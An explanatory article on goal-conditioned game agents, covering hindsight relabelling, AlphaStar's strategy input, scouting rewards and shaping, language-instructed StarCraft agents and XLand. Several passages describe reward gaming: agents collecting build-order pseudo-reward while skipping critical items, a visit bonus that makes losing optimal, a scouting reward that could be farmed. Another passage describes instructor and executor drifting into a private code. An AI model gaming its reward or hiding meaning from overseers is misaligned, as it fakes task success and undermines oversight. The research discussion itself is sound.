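# Game agents that take goals at run time: whether they adopt commanded subgoals and how far this generalises

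## What does it mean to give a game agent a goal at run time?

A game agent is a program that receives roughly what a player would see and sends back what a player would do, such as key presses, movements or orders to units. Researchers have built many such agents for a single purpose, usually winning one game, and fixed that purpose before the finished agent played. A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal as an extra input, so one neural network can pursue many goals and a person can switch between them while the program runs. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents of this kind that DeepMind trained in XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent DeepMind agent, also called SIMA 2, as a generalist agent for virtual worlds. It accepts instructions, which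 are goals that a person gives in words or images during play.

### An agent that can only win

Suppose engineers want a program that only has to win a strategy game. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, here a neural network. The policy is written π(a | h), the probability of taking action a given the history h of everything observed so far. The history matters because a player sees only part of the map at any moment, and an enemy base it saw two minutes ago is still there when it is out of view.

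The engineers also write a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens in the game, such as 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many games, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

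The goal of winning is defined by the reward function, which shapes the network during training but no longer affects it once the engineers freeze it. (Stooke and colleagues' agents do not even observe their reward.) Nobody can ask the finished agent to hold a bridge for ten minutes or scout what the opponent is building, because the network has no input for such requests.

### Adding the goal as an input

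The remedy is to write the policy as π(a | h, g), where g is the goal. At the start of each training episode a program draws a goal from some distribution p(g), feeds it to the network, and pays reward according to that goal. The objective becomes expected return averaged over goals:

J(π) = Σ_g p(g) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | g ]

In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) draw goals uniformly and call acting towards a particular goal g "commanding" that goal. Changing the goal changes which outcomes earn reward but not the rules of the world, so a door that opens to the left does so whatever the goal.

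For the learning algorithm, though, g is just more input, and nothing in the mathematics marks it as a command. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) combines the state and goal into one larger state, which makes the problem ordinary reinforcement learning. Training makes the network follow g only to the extent that doing so raises the average return. If the goal is wood in half the episodes and stone in the other half, a network that always fetches wood misses half the reward, so training will discourage ignoring g. If the wood is nearly always beside the stone, so that one walk serves for both goals, training will barely discourage it.

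Matthews and colleagues suspect that when a simulated four-legged "ant" must reach given points in a maze, the hard part is learning to walk, which is the same for every goal. In Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and dungeon exploration, different goals call for very different and often opposing behaviour. A high average score in a world like Craftax is therefore stronger evidence that an agent uses its goal input than a high average score in a world where a single routine serves most goals.

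### Universal value functions

Many reinforcement learners store what they have learnt in a value function, V(s), which estimates the return the agent can expect from state s. Early multi-goal systems kept a separate value function for each goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these with one function, V(s, g), that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. The main method starts with a table of known values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It finds a short vector for every row and column such that multiplying a state's vector by a goal's vector roughly reproduces the table entry. It then trains one network to produce the vector from the state and another to produce it from the goal, so the function can estimate values for goals that were never in the table. How good those estimates are depends on where the new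 goal lies. In a grid of four rooms, a function trained only on goals in three of them gave a policy for goals in the fourth that scored about 24 per cent, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and perfect play 100. Even that score relied on the fourth room's cells having appeared in training as states, though never as goals. Goals scattered among the training goals were easier. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, where each pellet counted as a goal, a function trained on 29 pellets approximated the separately learnt values for five others.

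### Hindsight relabelling

An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by accident, so it almost never receives reward and has little to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) address this by storing each step of an episode twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the agent did reach in that episode, and calculating the reward separately for each. They give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net to the right, where the same movements would have scored if the net had been further over.

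A three-by-three grid is enough to show what it means to give an agent a goal at run time. The cells are numbered by column and row, with (1,1) at the bottom left. The agent starts there, has three moves, and is told to reach goal A, the top-left cell (1,3). It receives a reward of 1 on entering the goal cell and 0 otherwise. Two steps up would reach the goal, but the agent is untrained and wanders to the right.

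| Move | From | To | Reward if the goal is A (1,3) | Reward if the goal is B (3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1,1) | (2,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Right | (2,1) | (3,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Up | (3,1) | (3,2) | 0 | 1 |

The episode earned no reward as an attempt to reach A. It happened to end at B, so it can be relabelled as an attempt to reach B. It is then a success by a shortest route, and with γ = 0.9 its return from the start is 0.9² = 0.81. The relabelling is valid because a step right from (1,1) leads to (2,1) under either goal. It requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy (going to B) from actions taken under another (trying for A).

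Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target string, with no credit for getting closer. A standard learner solved strings of up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved strings of 50 bits. Relabelling also let it solve three simulated robot-arm tasks almost perfectly, none of which it had solved without it. The best substitute goals were states the agent reached a little later in the same episode.

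Relabelling with one or a few goals still discards most of the information in an episode, since a walk across a map is relevant to hundreds of goals. Matthews and colleagues defined 512 goals in Craftax, from standing next to a tree to reaching a given dungeon level, and built a network that outputs values for all of them at once. Relabelling every episode 512 times would have run 264 times slower. Their network made progress on many hard goals but often did worse than ordinary goal-conditioned networks on easy ones. They attributed this to the commanded goal entering only at the output, so that the network must spread its computation over goals that were not commanded. Training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it, with the all-goals network as teacher, largely removed the weakness.

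### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning trains an agent without reward. Engineers collect recorded play and train the network to give high probability to the action the recorded player took next, by maximising the average of log π(a | h) over the recordings. One mistake can put the clone in a situation absent from the recordings and spoil all the remaining steps, so if it errs with probability ε at each of H steps, its expected loss can approach εH² rather than εH. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case the H² remains even if the learner can query the expert during training. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists many experiments in which such querying did help.

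Cloning can produce a skilled agent that takes no instructions. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a policy cloned from gameplay across hundreds of games, with language deliberately left out. *Cortex* (2026), a study of cloning in the shooter *Quake*, reports that NitroGen's training set was 40,000 hours of internet video in which an on-screen overlay shows the player's controller. The policy maps what is on screen to actions and has no input g for a requested goal.

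Cloning a policy that takes goals requires recordings labelled with goals, and these labels can be added in hindsight. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that treats any stretch of a recording as a successful attempt to reach the state in which it ended, and clones it as such. The three moves in the grid would become a demonstration of "go to B". However, every example then counts as a success, including any detour the agent made on the way, and the data no longer show that the agent had been sent to A. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) therefore also keeps the original goal and uses the mismatch between it and the outcome as negative feedback.

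### The forms a goal can take

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact encoding that the network receives, paired with an achievement function that measures progress towards the goal. In practice, forms of goal differ mostly in how easily someone can write the encoding and how reliably achievement can be checked.

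- A target state, such as a grid cell or a position for a puck. Checking is a matter of measuring a distance. The form makes little sense in games like Craftax, which generate a new world for each episode, because the agent never meets the same observation twice.
- A logical formula. XLand goals combine simple relations (near, on, seeing, holding) with "and", "or" and "not", as in holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The simulator can check such a goal exactly, provided that it has access to the positions of everything involved.
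- A sentence. Colas and colleagues give the example "find a red object or a wooden one", which covers a vast number of states in a few words. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that language can leave the physical details of progress unspecified, increasingly so as tasks get longer.
- An image or a video. A picture of the finished state pins down details that words miss, but the same survey notes that it can also mislead when the viewpoint or the look of an object changes. A video can specify the steps along the way too. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), a person types a prompt, a video model generates footage of the task in *Minecraft*, and a second model converts the footage into actions.

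Colas and colleagues add that a goal gets its meaning in two ways. The achievement function defines what counts as success, and the policy determines what the agent does when it receives the goal's code. Training is supposed to make the two agree, but it may not succeed.

### Whether it can, and whether it is trying to

In a strategy game such as *StarCraft II*, scouting means sending a unit to find out what the opponent is doing. It is usually a subgoal, a step towards a larger goal such as winning the battle. An observer who sees an agent send a lone unit across the map could explain it in at least three ways: the agent may be scouting because scouting helps it win, because its trainers rewarded it for scouting, or because someone told it to scout a minute ago.

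An agent that scouts to win, one with a trained taste for scouting, and one that was told to scout could all look identical in footage. They differ only when circumstances change. If the whole map is revealed, the agent that scouts to win should stop, whereas the one with a taste for scouting will carry on. If the instruction changes from "scout" to "defend", the agent that was scouting on instruction should turn back. Even scouting to win is ambiguous, because scouting may have won games during training and become a habit, or the agent's choice may still depend on whether there is anything left to find out. Stooke and colleagues saw their XLand agents seek out other players to gather information about them whatever the goal, which is consistent with either explanation.

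An agent's capabilities are the outcomes it can bring about when its behaviour is directed at them. Its motivation is what its behaviour is actually directed at, which doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives working definitions of both. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, with no tuning, it can be viewed as performing well at that goal. The second definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it. It also allows the same behaviour to be consistent with several goals at once, which is the problem with the scout.

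An agent can lack the motivation to pursue a goal it is capable of achieving, and this gap can be measured. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) had language models of early 2025 build towers from blocks whose heights they could learn only through noisy measurements. They tested each model on the component skills alone, calculated how well it would do if it used those skills fully, and placed its actual result on a scale from random play (0) to full use (1). For example, a model that built a 16 cm tower would score 0.5 if random choices gave 14 cm and full use of its skills gave 18 cm. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, though they could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. A test of the final tower alone would not have shown whether a model lacked the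 skills or failed to use them. Measuring before building is similar to scouting before fighting in a game.

There is no standard procedure for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that researchers must also look inside the network. If an agent takes goals at run time, however, the experimenter can change the goal g and hold everything else fixed, which is not possible with a single-purpose agent. Instructability is the degree to which changing the instruction changes what the agent tries to do, in the way the instruction asks. For example, an agent that gathers wood when told to has shown that it can gather wood, but if it gathers just as much when told to fetch water, it was not gathering wood because of the instruction.

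## How can a game agent be made to pursue a subgoal such as scouting?

Depending on how its engineers built it, an agent may scout in order to win, because it was trained to favour scouting for its own sake, or because it was told to. In real-time strategy games such as *StarCraft II*, players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies at the same time. A "fog of war" hides whatever lies beyond the sight of a player's own units and buildings. A worker sent into the fog to scout stops mining and may die. The benefit of scouting comes minutes later, and only if the player builds something different because of what the worker saw.

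The table compares four ways of getting an agent to do this.

| Method | What training rewards | What the agent receives as it plays | How to stop the scouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for winning | Winning | No request | Retrain the agent |
| Imitation and a strategy input | Winning, staying close to human play, following a given build order | A build order, or nothing | Retrain; a new build order changes what the agent builds, not whether it looks |
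| Scouting bonus | Winning, and learning about the opponent | No request to scout | Remove the bonus and retrain |
| Words | Often nothing, because the agent copies people who were following instructions | An instruction such as "scout" | Give another instruction |

### Reward for winning

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) presents AlphaStar, a *StarCraft II* agent rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. AlphaStar received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for late wins. It also received other rewards, but none for scouting.

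In principle a reward for winning is enough, because training should make scouting more common if it raises the chance of a win. But an untrained agent is very unlikely to come across a plan in which scouting helps. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of AlphaStar's developers, gives the example of the Banshee, a flying unit that can become invisible. To exploit an opponent's lack of defence against it, a player must discover that weakness by scouting, put up a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloak and then fly it well. Leaving out any step makes the plan worse than not trying it, so training doesn't reward the agent for learning only part of it.

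Vinyals and colleagues also trained an agent without any human examples. It reached 149 on a rating scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418.

AlphaStar started as an imitation of human players, who do scout. Training it with a reward for winning could then strengthen or weaken the habit, and people disagree about how much of it was left. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent, 2023), which describes a later agent called ROA-Star, argues from the published replays that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. It cites AlphaStar's defeats by the "cannon rush", in which the opponent builds attacking towers near the agent's base early in the game. A player who scouts in time can see this attack coming.

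Oriol Vinyals and Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author, however, gave examples of AlphaStar scouting when they discussed its games on a *StarCraft* talk show. They showed it checking whether an opponent had built a Lair, which gives access to stronger units, and described other cases in which it looked for particular buildings. They also conceded that it scouted less well than it did other things. Some of the disagreement about AlphaStar's scouting was over what the word means. Spectators saw AlphaStar notice approaching armies and send suitable defenders, but *StarCraft* players usually reserve "scouting" for finding out what the opponent has built.

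Neither side counted scouting trips in AlphaStar's public games. The two accounts are compatible if the agent scouted but made little use of what it saw, and an experiment by Huang and colleagues gives this some support. They trained their own copy of AlphaStar and played it against opponents that each followed one fixed strategy. The copy varied its first advanced buildings less from opponent to opponent than a version that was given help predicting the enemy's plans. When they plotted the copy's internal memory, games against different opponents did not separate into groups. However, the copy in the building comparison had trained for five days at about 11,000 steps a second, which gave it roughly a fortieth of the experience of DeepMind's agent, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about the agent that played on the public ladder.

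### Imitation and a strategy input

AlphaStar's policy has an extra input, z, which summarises a human player's strategy in one game. z lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. Vinyals and colleagues extracted these summaries from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent.

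Training uses the input z in two stages. During behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict the human player's next action while receiving the z of that same game. In a tenth of cases the engineers set z to zero, so the network also learns to play without it. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives a z drawn from the human games and gets "pseudo-rewards" for following it, in addition to the reward for winning. One pseudo-reward depends on the edit distance between the build order in z and the agent's own, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Others compare the records of what appeared during each game. Each type is active only a quarter of the time.

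A separate penalty applies whenever the agent's action probabilities differ from those of the network that imitates humans. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Vinyals and colleagues added these uses of human data one at a time, on a single map with both sides playing the same race.

| Training | Rating |
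|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with z and its pseudo-rewards | 1540 |

Without the penalty that kept the agent close to human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation. This is probably because habits that help only as part of a long plan disappear early in training, before the agent can carry out the rest of the plan. The strategy input then added 140 points, enough to win about two games in three against the version without it.

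In goal-conditioned terms, z is a goal that an engineer can choose. Vinyals and colleagues trained a set of test opponents by fixing z to hand-picked strategies, including a cannon rush and early flying units. But z has no entry for sending a worker to look at the enemy base, so nobody could use it to order AlphaStar to scout or to stop scouting. For the matches against people on the public ladder, the team left z out and let the agent choose its own strategy.

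An agent that receives z may not carry it out. Huang and colleagues measured the gap between the build order an agent received and the one it executed, and found that agents could earn much of the pseudo-reward by building the common military units on the list and skipping the critical items. Edit distance makes this easy because the penalty for omitting the one building on which a 20-item plan depends is no larger than the penalty for omitting a spare soldier.

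They needed agents that follow z for a particular purpose. AlphaStar trains in a "league", where the main agent plays against earlier versions of itself and against "exploiters", which are agents trained to find weaknesses. AlphaStar's exploiters receive no z. In the Tencent team's copy they gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent, perhaps because searching the whole space of strategies for a weakness becomes too hard once the opponent is strong. ROA-Star gives most of its exploiters a goal:

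- *Exploitative exploiters* start from the latest main agent and receive a z from the tenth of strategies with which it wins most often. They keep that z until their next reset, and so have time to perfect the details of a good plan.
- *Explorative exploiters* start from the network that imitates humans and receive a z from the 15 per cent of strategies that the main agent follows least faithfully. They look for weaknesses to unusual plans.

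For the explorative exploiters, Huang and colleagues replaced edit distance with a reward for each correct item in the build order before the first mistake. They also added a training term that raises the probability of the action the agent should have taken at that mistake. They report results for six build orders that agents had been following badly. After 400 million steps with AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards, the agents never completed the final item in any of the six. With the new training, they built it 50 to 80 per cent of the time when every earlier item was correct. The network had been capable of following these plans exactly, but the old reward gave it too little incentive to do so.

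### A bonus for scouting

Engineers can also reward the agent directly for scouting. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, with no discounting, and the agent has three plans. It can attack without scouting and win half its games. It can scout the enemy base once, prepare accordingly and win 80 per cent. Or it can send scouts in and out of the base all game, which allows ten visits but leaves no time to build an army, so it always loses. To encourage scouting, an engineer adds a reward of 0.1 for each visit.

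| Plan | Chance of winning | Visits | Reward for winning only | With 0.1 per visit | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack blind | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scout once, then attack | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Scout all game | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With the bonus, the best plan is to scout all game and lose. A smaller bonus would avoid this, but how small it must be depends on the length of the game. With time for ten visits, any bonus above about 0.09 makes scouting all game the best plan. If there were time for 40 visits, a bonus of 0.021 would be enough to do so.

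Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids the problem, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The engineer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state s is. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that moves to a better state gains, and one that moves back pays. Over a game with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

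F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γ^(T−1)F(s_(T−1), s_T) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential at the end of the game is always zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That is the same whatever the agent does, so the best plan without the extra reward is still the best plan with it.

In the example, let Φ be 0.1 from the moment the agent has seen the enemy base until the game ends, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the agent earns 0.1 on its first visit, nothing on later visits, and loses 0.1 when the game ends. The totals in the last column are therefore the same as for winning alone. Shaping gives the agent feedback as soon as it sees the base, so it can learn that step before it has mastered the rest of the plan. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but an agent with limited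 training may still settle on a poor one, and a badly chosen potential can slow its learning.

*A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (2019) uses commands in ordinary language to shape rewards in a small *StarCraft II* task, where the agent must train as many soldiers as possible. The game rewards the agent only after a sequence of steps such as building supply depots and barracks, so the method uses these commands to mark progress along the way.

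Huang and colleagues designed a scouting reward for ROA-Star that pays for information and not for visits. They first trained a separate model on about 121,000 human games to predict what the fog hides, including how many of each unit the opponent has, which technologies it is researching and where it has put important buildings. During training the simulator knows the true answers, so it can calculate the model's error H(t), the cross-entropy between the prediction and the truth. Every 30 seconds the agent receives

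r = max( H(t) − H(t_min), 0 ),

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds at which the error is lowest. If the error falls from 5.0 to 4.2 in that time, the agent earns 0.8. A scout that wanders over empty ground earns little, because the prediction hardly improves.

Huang and colleagues do not penalise the agent when its prediction error rises, because prediction naturally gets harder as a game goes on. As a result, the reward is not potential-based. With Φ = −H, the agent would lose as much reward when its knowledge went out of date as it would gain by refreshing it later. Under their rule, an agent could in principle collect the same reward repeatedly by letting its knowledge of the opponent go out of date and then scouting again. They do not report that this happened, and the agent was also rewarded for winning.

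The experiment compared two agents, each trained for five days. Only one had the scouting reward, and it also received the prediction model's summary of the opponent as an input. In 2,000 games between them, the agent with both additions discovered new enemy buildings markedly sooner. It also did better against four opponents with fixed strategies. Against one that relied on Stalkers, a mobile ground unit, it won 52 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for the agent without the additions. Against the other three, the gain was between 6 and 10 percentage points. Because the same agent had both additions, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from looking more often and how much from better understanding what was in view.

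The full ROA-Star agent trained for 50 days and played 20 games against each of three professional players, winning 10, 12 and 10. It received no z in these games, and it had no input for turning scouting on or off. Training rewarded it for gathering information as well as for winning, so it might keep scouting when the information no longer mattered, which would be goal misgeneralisation.

### Instructions in words

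*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) uses two networks to play a small strategy game called MiniRTS. An *instructor* writes orders in English, and an *executor* carries them out. The game has seven unit types, each strong against some of the others and weak against the rest, so it helps to find out which units the opponent is training before choosing an army.

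The data came from pairs of people playing against scripted opponents. One person could see the game and type instructions but could not control anything. The other controlled the units and was told to carry out the current instruction and not to try to win. If the second player strayed, the first could send a warning, and the researchers dropped players who did not follow instructions. This produced 5,392 games and about 76,000 instructions. Some of these start or stop scouting, such as "Use that one to scout and don't stop" and an instruction for the second player to bring the scout back to base to mine.

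Both networks learnt by behaviour cloning, with no reward for winning or scouting. For each unit, the executor weighs the five most recent instructions, because an old order to keep scouting may still apply to one unit after a new order is given to another. When the executor used only the latest instruction, the win rate against a cloned agent that used no instructions fell from 57.9 to 52.9 per cent. For comparison, the agent without instructions won 41.2 per cent of games against a copy of itself and drew 18.1 per cent.

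These win rates show that dividing the work helps, but an agent could win more games without following instructions any better. The executor's predictions of human actions are more direct evidence that it uses the instructions. Its average error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 3.15 without instructions and 2.88 with them, so the instructions made the recorded actions about 1.3 times as probable. A version that treated each instruction as a single symbol, instead of reading its words separately, did worse on both measures, partly because most instructions in the data occur only once.

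Hu and colleagues observed that their models learnt scouting from the human games. The executor also sometimes acted without instructions, which they attributed partly to people having done the same and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions. They did not measure how often scouts returned when the instructor recalled them, which would show whether the instruction controlled the scouting.

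Cloning keeps the words tied to their human meanings. If engineers then train the instructor and executor together to win, the pair can drift into using the words as a private code in which "scout" no longer means scouting. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), which also uses the MiniRTS data, found that training on many tasks at once counteracts this. In *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the instructor is a general-purpose language model that tells a MiniRTS agent which units to build. The model's prompts were based on the enemy's true army, so the agent did not have to scout for it.

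Words can also define the reward. *Motif* (2023) does this for *NetHack*, a dungeon-exploration game that reports events in short text messages. The language model Llama 2 reads pairs of messages and picks the one that suggests better progress. It prefers a message about a staircase to "It's solid stone", for example, and has no preference between that and an empty message. A smaller network r then learns to give preferred messages a higher reward, by fitting

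P(message 1 preferred) = e^{r(1)} / (e^{r(1)} + e^{r(2)}),

and an agent learns to play by reinforcement learning on r. Agents trained on this reward alone reached higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. The method depends on what the language model knows about the game, and another model, FLAN-T5, described *NetHack* as a first-person shooter.

Rewriting the prompt changes which messages Llama 2 prefers, and so what the agent learns to pursue. But this happens before and during training, and the finished agent does not accept commands. *MaestroMotif* (2024) adds some control at run time. A person describes several skills in words, and a language model's preferences provide a separate reward for each. The language model also writes code that combines the trained skills to carry out a new request. Starting or stopping a skill then requires changing the code but not the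 networks that perform the skills.

### StarCraft agents built on language models

In several recent agents, a general language model plays *StarCraft II* by choosing actions from a written menu that includes scouting. The menu in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) has four scouting entries, each for a different unit type. The model doesn't have to discover how to scout, but it still has to decide when. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of language models across many video games, found that two small Llama models mostly repeated simple actions such as scouting and mining, with little sign of a strategy, so judging them by the number of scouting trips would overrate them.

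*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) gives the agent a model that predicts, in text, what the player would see after a proposed action, so the agent can revise the action before taking it. This raised win rates by 30, 15 and 30 per cent against three levels of the built-in opponent.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from action, much as Hu and colleagues did. GPT-6 sets goals that last about a minute, and a fast model called JEV chooses an action about once a second. Neither model was trained on the game. The paper's clearest example of a subgoal is building a second base, which costs 400 minerals. When JEV played alone, it kept buying whatever it could afford. In 20 minutes, it never had more than 335 minerals when choosing an action, so building a second base was never among its options.

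With GPT-6 planning, the agent expanded about three minutes into each of its four wins, two of which came against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. The plan reaches JEV as text, and replacing it changes the subgoal without retraining. The plan also limits which actions JEV can choose. Once the planner has decided to save for a base, ordinary code can hide less important purchases until the agent has enough money. The agent therefore keeps to the plan partly because JEV has fewer alternatives. Ma and colleagues do not attribute the whole improvement to planning, because the systems with and without the planner also differed in other ways, and JEV without the planner faced a much weaker opponent.

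*Adaptive Command* (2025) uses language models to adjust a trained *StarCraft II* policy during play. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains policies that take a command as input.

A language model can also write the whole game-playing program in advance. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents the raw interface to *StarCraft II* and an empty file, and let them experiment until they had a program that plays without calling any model. Three sessions with GPT-6 Astra produced programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the game's strongest built-in cheating opponent.

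In another session, the coding agent noticed that it had nearly run out of time in a game it won. It replayed the game with extra logging and found that its "attacking" army was wandering because the program had no record of where any enemy building stood. It added a routine that sends several squads to search the whole map, and the repeat game took 67 per cent less time. The coding agent wrote this routine because searching helped to win, but the finished program searches because the routine is in its code, and a person could switch it off by editing the file.

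## How did the XLand agents learn to pursue goals they had not been trained on?

In XLand, the goal changes from one game to the next, whereas a *StarCraft II* agent always plays the same game, however many ways it can win. Stooke and colleagues trained agents on about 700,000 XLand games and then tested them zero-shot on games held out of training.

### Worlds, goals and rewards

An XLand task has three parts:

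- The *world* is a 3D landscape of ramps and floors at different heights, with starting positions for the players and objects.
- The *game* gives each player a goal. Most games have two or three players.
- The *co-players* are the policies that control the other players.

The agent sees the scene in first person and is told its own goal but not those of the other players. It can move, look around, hold an object and use a gadget. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other "tags" an object or player, which vanishes for three seconds and then reappears where it started. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

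The same goal can require different behaviour in different tasks. If the goal is to hold a purple or a yellow sphere, the agent should usually go to the nearer one. But if a co-player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should fetch the yellow one. If the co-player tags the agent on sight, the agent should first get out of view.

Stooke and colleagues built XLand's logical goals from 212 statements, such as "the black cube is on the orange floor". These apply the relations near (within one metre), on, see and hold to nine objects, two kinds of player ("me" and "opponent") and five colours of floor. An option consists of statements or their negations joined by "and", and a goal consists of one or more options joined by "or".

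Let φᵢⱼ be 1 if statement j of option i is true and 0 if it is false. The reward at each step is then

r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ.

The minimum for an option is 1 only if every statement in it is true, and the maximum across options is 1 if at least one option is true. An example goal is "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it".

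| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the purple sphere | 1 | 0 |
| Agent is near the yellow sphere | 0 | 1 |
| Agent sees the opponent | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent is not holding the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 |
| Option 1 (minimum of the first two rows) | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 (minimum of the last three statements) | 0 | 1 |
| Reward (maximum of the options) | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four statements are true in each state, but only state B earns a reward, because XLand has no partial credit. The agent receives the reward at every step while the goal is satisfied, so its undiscounted return is the number of steps it spends in a rewarding state. The best policy therefore reaches such a state quickly and stays there.

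With three options of three statements each, drawn from about 200 statements, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals, so an agent can practise only a tiny fraction of them.

The agent does not observe its reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has satisfied the goal. Hiding the reward makes XLand a stricter test, because an agent that could see its reward might ignore the goal, wander until the reward appeared and then stand still.

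### How the network uses its goal

Stooke and colleagues designed the network to handle goals that contain "or", as XLand's do. The first part processes the image and keeps a memory of the episode without receiving the goal. The second part predicts which of the goal's statements are currently true, which it learns from the correct answers the simulator supplies during training. The third part, the goal-attention module, uses the goal to select the relevant information from the memory.

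The module does this once for the whole goal and once for each option. For each, it also estimates the return the agent would get by pursuing it until the end of the episode. These estimates should obey a rule that Stooke and colleagues call value consistency. Let V*(g) be the highest return that any policy could expect for the goal g, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be its options, each treated as a goal of its own. Then

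V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(gᵢ).

Any state that satisfies one option also satisfies the whole goal, so a player who pursued only the best option would earn at least what that option is worth. The whole goal can be worth more, because the player can switch options if an opponent blocks the first.

A network's estimates can break this rule during training. Suppose it predicts 400 rewarded steps for the whole goal but 450 for option 2. If both estimates are right, the agent would do better by acting as if option 2 were its entire goal. The module therefore gives most weight to the internal state it computed for option 2 when the agent chooses its action. Training also moves the whole goal's internal state and estimated value towards those of the better option. In the trained agent, the estimates satisfied the rule about 90 per cent of the time on goals with more than one option.

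In one test episode, the goal gave the agent three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. At first the agent could see the pyramid and the floor but not the sphere, and the floor option had the highest estimate. About two and a half seconds later the agent saw the sphere, the estimate for that option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead. This is a limited form of choosing a subgoal, since the goal already listed the alternatives.

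The agent's network receives the goal only after the memory stage, so the memory does not depend on which goal the agent has been pursuing. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is why the agents coped when the goal changed mid-episode, which had never happened in training.

### Choosing tasks to train on

Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent little, because it either always succeeds or always fails. Stooke and colleagues therefore filtered them, in a process they call dynamic task generation. The agent plays each proposed task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it passes three filters:

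1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so the task is not too easy.
2. The agent nearly always beats the control policy, so the task is not too hard.
3. The control policy scores badly, so success requires more than random movement.

The paper gives example thresholds for the filters: the agent must never score above 450, it must beat the control policy by more than 2 in all ten episodes, and the control policy must average less than 5. The four invented tasks below show how these thresholds would apply.

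| Agent's ten scores | Average score of random actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All above 600 | 0 | Rejected as too easy |
| Eight scores of 0 and two of 40 | 0 | Rejected as too hard |
| Between 100 and 200 | 60 | Rejected because random actions do well |
| Between 20 and 300 | 1 | Accepted |

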